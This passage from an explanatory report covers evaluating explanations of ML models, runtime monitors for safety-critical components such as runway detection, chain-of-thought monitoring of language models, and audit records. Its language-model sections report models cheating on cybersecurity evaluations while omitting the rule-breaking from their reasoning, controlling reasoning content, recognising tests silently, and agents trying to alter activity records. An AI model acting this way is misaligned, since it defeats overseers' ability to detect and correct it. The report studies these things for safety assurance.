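Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations differently. Suppose a model gives a triage note with the words "chest pain", "sweating" and "nausea" a score of 0.9 for a heart attack, and one explanation picks out "chest pain" while another picks out "sweating". Sufficiency favours the explanation whose words best preserve the score when the others are removed. The score is 0.6 with "chest pain" alone and 0.2 with "sweating" alone, so "chest pain" does better (a drop of 0.3 against 0.7). Comprehensiveness favours the explanation whose removal lowers the score most. The score is 0.8 without "chest pain" and 0.6 without "sweating",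 so "sweating" does better (a drop of 0.3 against 0.1) because it forms a strong combination with "nausea".

Even a single measure can give either result, depending on which changes the tester makes. In the earlier example with findings A and B, for instance, a simpler method than Shapley's scores each finding by how much removing it lowers the output, which is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

| Removed | Actual drop | Shapley prediction | Simple method's prediction |
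|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If the tester removes only one finding at a time, the simple method has an infidelity of 0 and Shapley's has 0.01. If the tester gives all three rows equal weight, Shapley's has about 0.007 and the simple method about 0.013, so the order reverses. A team that knows this can choose the test that favours its preferred method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test that Shapley values always pass, because it checks whether the attributions add up to the total change in output, which Shapley values do by construction. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies another measure, which runs from −1 to 1. A supplier who reports "faithfulness of 0.8" tells the assessor very little unless they also name the measure and say how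 the team altered the inputs.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until its purpose is specified. Someone must decide which comparisons matter, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. For the railway camera, the claim is that the model reads the lamps of the correct signal, so the useful comparisons change either the lamp or the bridge behind it and keep the other fixed. Blacking out random squares has little bearing on this claim. It also creates images unlike any in the training data, which may be enough to lower the score.

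Another approach is to create a case where the answer is known. The railway's engineers could deliberately train a second model that relies on the bridge, then ask colleagues who don't know this to find the fault from the highlighted regions. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran tests of this type and found that the methods they tried were ineffective when the user did not already know which false cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attributions also pointed to a false cue in models that did not use it. A team that claims its explanations would expose a wrong cue should therefore test them with several cues, including subtle ones, and on models without the fault.

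### Testing usefulness to people

When an explanation is meant for an operator, researchers must show that it helps the operator as well as that it is faithful. To test the earlier claim that radiologists can tell from the highlighted image regions when to overrule a model, researchers need to measure how often radiologists correct the model when it is wrong and how often they accept its output when it is right. They must also compare radiologists who see the explanation with radiologists who see only the model's output. Otherwise they may credit the explanation with an improvement that the output alone would have produced.

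*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of published studies, includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. If the experiment had not tested the prediction alone, the map would have appeared to add six points. Such careful designs are rare, and the review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

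The type of task also matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles in three stages. Participants got 37.0 per cent right working alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely moved when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation had not made them more accurate.

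In a second study, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people similar puzzles with different forms of help, choosing the puzzles so that the AI was wrong on four out of ten. People who received written explanations from a language model corrected only 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors, yet they rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5. People who saw the AI's probabilities for each answer corrected 37.5 per cent, although the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant.

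Explanations did much better with verbal logic questions. Eighty people took part, and the AI was again wrong on four questions in ten. Those who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5 per cent right, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only its answers. They corrected 47.5 per cent of its errors, the best rate of any group but still less than half. The results probably differ because a reader can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify.

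The participants in these studies were not safety operators. They also worked with an AI that was wrong 40 per cent of the time, which keeps people alert, whereas a radiologist whose system errs once in fifty scans may stop checking. Researchers often have to add errors because a realistic session would contain too few to measure, but the safety argument must then justify assuming that operators will stay as watchful in daily work.

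Studies with professionals give more direct evidence about the claim. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave each person 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or its step-by-step reasoning for a single diagnosis. The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the plain diagnosis. The second comparison matters most for explainability, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

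Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to radiologists being better able to judge whether the AI was right. But the step-by-step diagnoses were themselves more often correct (80 per cent, against 75 for the plain ones), which suggests a less impressive explanation. Radiologists who read the reasoning were also no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. They followed them 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25.0 or 30.6 per cent for those given the plain output, depending on whether its brief justification was correct. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the correctness of the advice. That advantage was not significant on the cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, perhaps because this restriction left out the cases where help mattered most.

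The list of five diagnoses had a clearer effect, and it was harmful. Radiologists who received it followed wrong advice 63.3 to 80.0 per cent of the time. Doctors routinely make such lists themselves, so a designer could have defended the format as familiar to its audience. Ward and Habli's retinal example supports its own format in the same way.

Chanda and colleagues tested their concept-based explanations on 76 dermatologists, each of whom diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Average accuracy, with moles and melanomas weighted equally, was 79.9 per cent with the AI's diagnosis and 82.7 per cent with the explanation added. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. However, everyone saw the explanations in the second phase, on the same images, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely,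 since doctors remember medical images poorly. Giving half the participants the explanations first would have shown whether it did. Among the 25 dermatologists tested with a dedicated eye tracker, the gain was not significant.

### Does safety need explainability?

Because of results like these, researchers disagree about whether explanations belong in a safety argument at all. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that doctors should not rely on explanations of individual outputs. A heat map of a chest X-ray may show which part of the lung the model used, but not whether it used a sign of pneumonia or something irrelevant there. Doctors tend to assume that the model used what they would have used, so they trust it more than they should. Medicine already accepts drugs on the basis of trials,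 even when nobody fully understands how they work. Ghassemi and colleagues want AI to be judged the same way, through thorough validation on varied patients in more than one hospital.

Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can mislead. Ward and Habli, drawing on earlier research, mention three ways this can happen: the explanation may not capture cause and effect, several quite different explanations may match equally well, and a slight change in the input may produce a very different explanation.

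Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) agrees that explanations of black boxes are unreliable but concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly. She points out that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often negligible with well-structured data. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used.

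Those who favour validation have two good replies. First, readable models have a weaker record with images and sound, although Rudin and other researchers are working on this. Second, people can misuse a model even when they can read it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information.

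A third position is that explanations catch errors that tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example. Models trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The records showed this because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A system that used the prediction to send low-risk patients home could have killed patients with asthma. More test data of the same type would only have confirmed the pattern, since every hospital gave these patients extra care, but doctors who could read the model saw the problem at once.

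A trial of the whole system, including what happens to the patients it sends home, would also have found the error, but it would have put patients at risk to discover something a doctor could find by reading the model. A stronger argument for validation is that the doctors found the error in a readable model. The planted-cue experiments suggest that people given explanations of an opaque network may overlook a fault unless they already suspect it.

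The two sides disagree partly because they have different audiences in mind. Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to explanations for doctors at the bedside, and accept that developers can use the same techniques to find faults. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) used these techniques to look for faults in a system that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. They found the explanations valuable as evidence but not enough to assure safety.

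The evidence supports the claim that explanations help engineers more readily than the claim that they help operators. An engineer can check an explanation with a new test, so a misleading one only wastes some time, but an operator usually has to act on the explanation. If a safety argument relies on operators using explanations to catch errors, it needs a controlled study of those operators. If the data form a table of meaningful quantities, the team should also try an interpretable model, and an assessor can ask how it compares with the opaque one. If the opaque model performs much better, the safety argument has to rely mainly on validation.

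### Large language models

Usefulness and faithfulness can differ especially widely when a large language model writes its own explanation. Step-by-step reasoning that had no influence on the model's answer can still help a radiologist, who can check it against the scan, but it would not show an investigator why the model gave that answer.

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 test questions with hints about the answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), when a hint changed the response, Claude mentioned it in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek in 39 per cent. However, Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the text doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed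 other measures of faithfulness.

The alternative is to look inside the network. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain fully how its models operate by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that it was now concentrating on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It changed direction partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and partly because Anthropic needs to find the causes of actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems. A team at Google DeepMind had similarly turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

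Some researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in October 2026 that most neurons in large language models have one main job, which would make the networks much easier to understand than people had thought. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this work important but does not think it shows that the problem is nearly solved. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also not enough to know what billions of them will do together on a new input.

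Anthropic's newer tools are meant to give partial explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. But the training rewards only the reconstruction, so it does not directly ensure that the words mean what a human reader takes them to mean. When the researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without writing so, and they checked such findings with independent methods. Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line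 of defence. A developer could therefore use one to support a claim that investigators can find and confirm the cause of a particular failure, provided that they confirm it by another method, such as removing the suspected cause and checking whether the behaviour stops.

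## Supporting a claim of monitorability

Explanations can help investigators find out why a model failed. A claim of monitorability concerns an earlier moment, when someone or something could still prevent the harm. For the claim to be true, four conditions have to hold together:

- **A signal.** The component, or equipment around it, produces information that a monitor can observe during operation.
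- **A link to hazardous failure.** The signal changes when the component fails dangerously or is about to, and seldom changes otherwise.
- **Enough time.** The system can detect the problem, decide what to do and finish doing it before harm occurs.
- **A safe fallback.** The system has something safer to switch to, which stays safe however often the monitor triggers it.

Suppose a camera and a neural network locate the runway for a landing aircraft. If a monitor rejects the network's output, the pilot can go around, which means abandoning the approach and climbing away. One go-around is routine, but several in a row use up fuel, so the safety of the fallback depends partly on how often the monitor is wrong.

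The time condition is a sum:

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm).

The warning has to come in time even in the worst case, because an average hides the occasions when it comes too late. Some monitoring fails this condition by design. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses a language model to review about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding agents' traffic, with a delay of roughly 30 minutes. By then a colleague may already have merged the agent's code. Such a review helps people repair damage, but it cannot support a claim that the monitor prevents it. The same analysis points out that the link condition can fail when a company swaps in a new model, because the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one until someone updates them.

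### What a monitor can decide in principle

Runtime verification is a formal theory of monitoring in which a monitor checks a running program against a precise requirement. The monitor observes only the events so far, a finite sequence *u*, while the requirement covers everything the program will ever do. The sequence *u* is a "good prefix" if the requirement will hold however events continue, and a "bad prefix" if no continuation can satisfy it. Because *u* may be neither, *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) gives the monitor three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive.

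An inconclusive verdict is acceptable if some future event could settle it. For example, the requirement "The aircraft holds its altitude until the controller clears it to descend" remains undecided while the aircraft flies level, but clearance would satisfy it and an early descent would violate it. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) defines a requirement as monitorable if every finite sequence *u* has some finite continuation *v* that makes *uv* a good or a bad prefix. A sequence with no such continuation is an "ugly" prefix, and a requirement with even one ugly prefix is non-monitorable.

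"The system never gives guidance from an image more than 0.2 seconds old" is monitorable. An execution up to the first use of a stale image is a bad prefix, so the monitor can report the violation immediately. It can never report "true", since a violation might still come, but a safety monitor doesn't need to. "Whenever the camera feed fails, it eventually recovers" is not monitorable. No amount of observation can settle it, because a dead feed might still recover and a feed that has always recovered might later fail permanently. Adding a deadline makes the requirement monitorable. If the feed must recover within two seconds, the monitor can report a violation once two seconds have passed without recovery.

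Requirements that forbid something generally avoid this problem. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves that a requirement of the form "this bad thing never happens" always has a violation that a monitor could detect after finitely many events, unless nothing could violate it.

"Monitorable" has two meanings in runtime verification. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks introduced the idea in 2006 for a requirement together with a particular sequence of events. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) explains that later researchers extended it to requirements in general, some demanding that a verdict stay possible after every sequence and others only after at least one. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives an example that meets only the weaker definition: "*p* holds now, and holds again and again for ever." Let *p* be a successful self-test. If the self-test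 at start-up fails, the monitor can report a violation immediately. If it succeeds, the monitor will never reach a verdict and is useless from then on, but a supplier could still call the requirement monitorable in the weaker sense.

The theory of monitorability assumes that a monitor can observe the events the requirement mentions, which is the hardest part for machine learning. The requirement "The network never marks a runway where there is none" is monitorable in theory because it forbids an event. But checking it requires knowing where the runway is, and if other equipment could always provide that information, the aircraft would hardly need the network. A monitor for an ML component therefore has to measure something else that tends to accompany errors, and only tests can show how closely the two correlate.

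### Kinds of monitor and what they miss

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, classify the available methods by what each one monitors and test three of them on runway detection.

The simplest monitor checks the **operating domain**. It compares current conditions with written limits, using sensors that don't depend on the network. In the runway study, it accepted an image only if the aircraft was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side, and met four other limits on its path and attitude. Engineers can read and verify such rules, which makes this monitor the easiest to certify. However, the monitor cannot detect errors that the network makes inside the limits, or conditions that nobody measures. The study's operating domain also required clear daylight,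 which the monitor could not check because the data contained no weather information. Training data may also fall outside the limits. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset were inside all six, and the researchers had to discard the rest.

A second approach is to detect **unfamiliar inputs** (out-of-distribution detection). Dario and colleagues used a basic version that measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and quantity of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training data. This can catch noise from a failing sensor. It will probably miss a new kind of object that is no brighter or more detailed than familiar ones. It will probably also miss errors on images that look ordinary, as Burton and Herd warned.

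**Uncertainty estimates** come from the model itself or from variations on it. The system can discard outputs whose confidence score is below a threshold. Developers can also measure disagreement among several trained models, or among repeated runs of one model with random units switched off. Conformal prediction uses held-back data to calculate a range of answers that will contain the right one with a chosen frequency. All of these methods miss confident mistakes, which neural networks make often. Models trained on the same images may agree on the same wrong answer, and conformal prediction guarantees the chosen frequency only on average, over data like the held-back data, so it gives no guarantee for a particular approach in fog.

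In a related method, a monitor learns the ranges of the network's internal values when its outputs are correct, and rejects an output if the values fall outside those ranges.

**Plausibility checks** test the output against knowledge of the task. For example, a runway outline should have a certain shape, and it should not vanish in one frame and return in the next. Somebody who knows the task has to write these checks. The checks miss any mistake that looks reasonable, such as an outline of the right shape that stays around a parallel taxiway for the whole approach.

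Finally, the system can compare the output with a **second channel**, such as satellite positioning, another sensor or a different model. If two channels each err once in 1,000 decisions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million decisions. If one in ten of the first channel's errors also affects the second, both will be wrong once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Fog can cause such shared errors because it affects every camera on the aircraft. A disagreement between the channels shows only that at least one is wrong. Dario and colleagues note that vision tasks often have no simple alternative to a neural network, so the second channel may well share the weaknesses of the first.

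A different model can still add information. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses detectors that miss people. A detector's internal signals can look normal when it has missed someone, so the method compares those signals with the signals of a large general-purpose vision model.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Researchers have focused much of their effort on detecting unfamiliar inputs, assuming that a model is reliable on data like its training data and unreliable elsewhere. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how much safety a perfect detector would provide. They could simulate one because they knew which images came from the familiar test set and which they had added or altered. They then counted how many of each network's errors it would have caught, in 54 combinations of network and dataset.

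Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in most cases. It did worse with images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or manipulated to fool the network. The errors it missed were on familiar images, which it accepted by definition. It also rejected many correct outputs. In one example, a network still classified 80 per cent of images correctly after the researchers had brightened them noticeably, and the perfect detector would have rejected all of those correct answers.

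The 7 per cent figure probably makes the detector look better than it is, because these test sets contained many unfamiliar images. Suppose that in operation one image in 100 is unfamiliar and the model always gets it wrong, while it gets 5 per cent of familiar images wrong. In 100,000 images, that makes 1,000 errors on unfamiliar images and 4,950 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch 17 per cent of the errors.

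Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones. The monitors that were best at spotting unfamiliar images were not always the best at spotting errors. This criterion also affects how engineers build a monitor. They usually fit it to all the training data as examples of normal input, but one of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues left out such images, a simple monitor detected 77 per cent of errors on average instead of 75, with almost no increase in false alarms.

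Dario and colleagues used the stricter test on 2,212 simulated runway images. Each figure is a percentage of all the images.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal activity | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

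Together the three monitors caught nearly half the errors, and each caught some that the others missed. But they rejected 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2 per cent without any monitor. The internal-activity monitor improved most on random rejection. Of the outputs it rejected, 38 per cent were wrong, nearly twice the proportion in the whole set.

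The comparison with chance is not a fair test of the operating-domain monitor, which is meant to enforce limits whether or not the network is right. The monitors were also deliberately simple, and the researchers counted an output as wrong unless the predicted outline closely matched the true one. Dario and colleagues still judge that such monitors reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use.

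A further experiment used degraded images. With medium defocus blur, the network was wrong on 42 per cent of images, and the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every image, including those the network got right. With medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39 per cent of images, but the monitor caught errors on only 6 per cent of images. A team that claims its monitor "detects degraded images" should therefore test each kind of degradation that the operating domain allows.

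More recent work tries to monitor what the network has recognised. EASA's guidance names three things to monitor: the input, the output, and the system's internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) states that the third has lacked a monitor. It proposes discarding an output if the internal features that normally support it are absent, even when the image looks valid and the output has high confidence.

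### Rare failures and false alarms

A monitor can have impressive test results and still produce alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose a component fails dangerously once in 1,000 decisions. Its monitor detects 95 per cent of these failures and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of correct decisions. In 20,000 decisions, the expected numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
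| Failures | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,018 | 18,982 | 20,000 |

Only 19 of the 1,018 alarms are real, or 1.9 per cent, and one decision in 20,000 still fails unnoticed. In general, if *p* is the failure rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When failures are rare, *p* is tiny and the false alarms dominate, because there are so many more correct decisions to raise them on.

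The monitor still detects 95 per cent of failures, but whether the claim of monitorability holds depends on what happens after each alarm. If the system discards one camera image and waits for the next, an alarm on one decision in 20 may have almost no effect. If the pilot has to abort the landing after each alarm, the aircraft may never land. If a person has to investigate every alarm, they will find about 53 false ones for each real one, and once they stop checking carefully, the effective detection rate will be far below 95 per cent.

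For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Engineers can raise the monitor's threshold, but it will then miss more failures. They can also require three alarms in a row. If the monitor's errors on successive images were independent, false alarms would fall to about one in 8,000, while detection would fall to 86 per cent. But successive images are very similar, so glare that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two. Waiting for three images also leaves less time to react.

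Undetected failures need a separate argument. If the safety assessment allows one unnoticed failure in a million decisions, the monitor in the example has to detect 99.9 per cent of failures. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to see the monitor detect about 3,000 failures without missing any, and the component would have to make around three million decisions to produce that many. Testers can create failures artificially, but then they have to argue that these resemble real ones. An overall detection rate can also hide a weakness in particular conditions. If the missed failures all occur on night approaches, for example, the monitor may offer little protection at night.

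An assessor should therefore ask for the detection rate for each type of failure, the expected number of alarms per hour, and evidence of how people or machines respond. For the runway camera, the claim might be: "Within the stated operating domain, the monitor rejects at least 99 per cent of dangerously wrong runway outlines early enough for a go-around, and causes no more than one unnecessary go-around in 500 landings."

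### The written reasoning of language models

Unlike a camera network, many large language models now write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a monitor (usually another language model) can read these steps. In a paper published in July 2025, 41 researchers called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety (Galetti, 2026, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*). It was fragile because developers had not designed the reasoning to be a safety signal, and a change of architecture could remove it.

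OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict the features of an agent's behaviour that matter to the people using it. Under this definition, monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor. A better monitor can raise it without any change to the model, so a result for one model-monitor pair may not hold for another. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence.

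OpenAI measured monitorability with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, of three types:

- **Intervention.** The testers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
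- **Outcome property.** The testers can measure something about the result independently, such as whether a program cheats its own tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

OpenAI plots the results on a scale called G-mean², which multiplies the share of true cases the monitor detects by the share of other cases it correctly clears. The monitor in the base-rate example would score 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, although fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real. The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so it is good for comparing models but insufficient for a safety argument about a particular use.

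In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to monitor, but it used more computing, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Asking the model follow-up questions also helped, mainly because of the reasoning it wrote before replying. Further reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, but OpenAI examined only two training runs. The conference paper on this work, *Monitoring Monitorability*, calls leading models "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". Monitorability scores were very low in one evaluation, which tested whether models tell users what they want to hear.

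A year later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were now weakening. AISI researchers had forecast this in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), partly from interviews with 25 experts. The technical report behind the December findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), added that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

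AISI measures, among other things, how hard a problem a model can solve without written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that earlier models could manage mathematical problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed problems that would take about 40. A monitor can read only what a model writes, so the more a model can do without writing, the less its written reasoning has to reveal.

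Testers can also measure how well a model controls the content of its reasoning when instructed to. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that, in March 2026, 13 models succeeded between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. By October, OpenAI reported 60.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* in Financial Express. OpenAI considers a high score undesirable because it means the reasoning is a less dependable signal. These tests measure an ability, and AISI gives no figure for how often models use it without instructions. AISI also found that models still struggle to maintain this control over tens of thousands of words.

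A model can also leave out the signal without being instructed to. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five sometimes broke the rules to succeed. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some wrote hardly any reasoning about the step that broke the rules. A monitor can therefore find nothing suspicious in the reasoning even when the model has cheated. The researchers also adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which can make it miss more violations, so AISI describes its counts as lower bounds.

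AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. 凤凰网 also reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own activity records, their written reasoning remained transparent. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, and new designs could speed it up. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns that models that do more of their reasoning internally, or exchange information with each other in a form people can't read, could quickly become much harder to monitor. It wants companies to publish externally verified evidence about this.

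Tests may also overstate monitorability if models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. A developer who relies on written reasoning in a safety argument should repeat the measurements whenever the model or the monitor changes. Results from an earlier model are weak evidence for a later one, because one of these measures rose from 16 to 61 per cent between two models from the same company.

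## Supporting a claim of auditability

A test result for one version of a model may not hold for the next, so an assessor has to know which version each result came from. The assessor usually depends on the maker's records for this. To support a claim of auditability, the maker has to show that an outside examiner can:

- reconstruct which data, code, settings and decisions produced the deployed model
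- repeat the results on which the safety argument relies most
- question the people responsible, because records rarely contain all their reasons.

An examiner can repeat a test closely if the maker has kept the model's weights, the test data and the software that prepares the data. Repeating the training is harder, because training usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, and small differences in how processors round their sums can build up. A second run on the same data tends to produce a model with similar performance but different weights, so the maker has to keep the original weights.

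Even a simple recount can reveal an error. METR (2026), a US nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a staff survey that the AI company Anthropic had cited as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much information about the risk. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on other evidence.

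### Records from each stage

The law sets minimum periods for keeping some logs and documents, but an audit needs more than the law lists.

| Stage | Records | What an examiner can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Hazard analysis; source of each requirement; assumptions about the operating domain | Why the component must behave as specified |
| Data collection | Time, place and equipment for each item; items removed and why; a fixed copy of each dataset version | Whether the data cover the operating domain |
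| Labelling | Instructions; who labelled each item; disagreements and corrections | Whether the labels taught the model a mistake |
| Training | Code, settings and random seeds; any pretrained model; rejected runs | How the team arrived at this model |
| Testing | Test data; result for every case; excluded cases and why | Whether the reported score is right |
| Release | Fingerprint of the model; known weaknesses; who accepted them and on what grounds | Who knew what when the system entered service |
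| Operation | Installed version; inputs and outputs around each event; alarms; later changes | What the system did on a particular day |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Rejected runs matter too, though teams often forget to keep them. If a team trained fifty models and chose the one with the best score on the test data, that score probably overstates how well the model performs.

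The examiner must be able to trace a requirement to its tests, and an output on a particular train back to the data behind it. Without links between its parts, an archive can contain everything in the table and still be of little use.

### Tracing a missed signal

Suppose the train on the branch line, which uses a camera and a neural network to read signals, passes a red signal on a clear evening. A signaller notices and stops the train by radio, and nobody is hurt. An independent investigator works backwards from the train.

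1. **The event.** The train's recorder has the camera images and the component's output, which was "proceed" with 96 per cent confidence. The signal's control log confirms that the signal was red. The monitor did nothing, since the images were sharp and the confidence was high.
2. **The model version.** The recorder also has the fingerprint of the installed model, which matches release 3.2 in the maker's archive. The investigator runs release 3.2 on the saved images and gets the same wrong answer, so a fault in the train's computer is unlikely. In the images, low sun behind the train is reflecting off the unlit green lens and making it look lit.
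3. **The training data.** The maker never recorded low sun as a condition. From the time, place and direction of each image, the investigator works out that 240 of the 30,000 training images show a signal lit this way.
4. **The labels.** The investigator compares the 240 labels with the signal logs. In 60 cases the signal was red and the label says "proceed". The labellers had seen only the images, and their instructions told them to mark whichever lamp looked lit.
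5. **The requirement.** The data specification asked for day, night, rain and fog. The hazard analysis did mention glare, but its authors were thinking of sun in the camera, which hides the signal and stops the train.
6. **The accepted risk.** The test report left three low-sun images out of the score as "ambiguous". A tester explains that two colleagues could not agree which lamp was lit, and that nobody thought of looking up the log. The safety manager who signed the release says she saw the score but not the list of exclusions.

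The operator now knows which trains carry release 3.2 and can order them to stop at every signal when the sun is low behind them. The team's explainability evidence would not have revealed the fault, because the model was responding to the lamps of the correct signal. Without the interviews, the investigator would have known that three images were missing from the score but not how the manager came to sign.

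### Where the trail breaks

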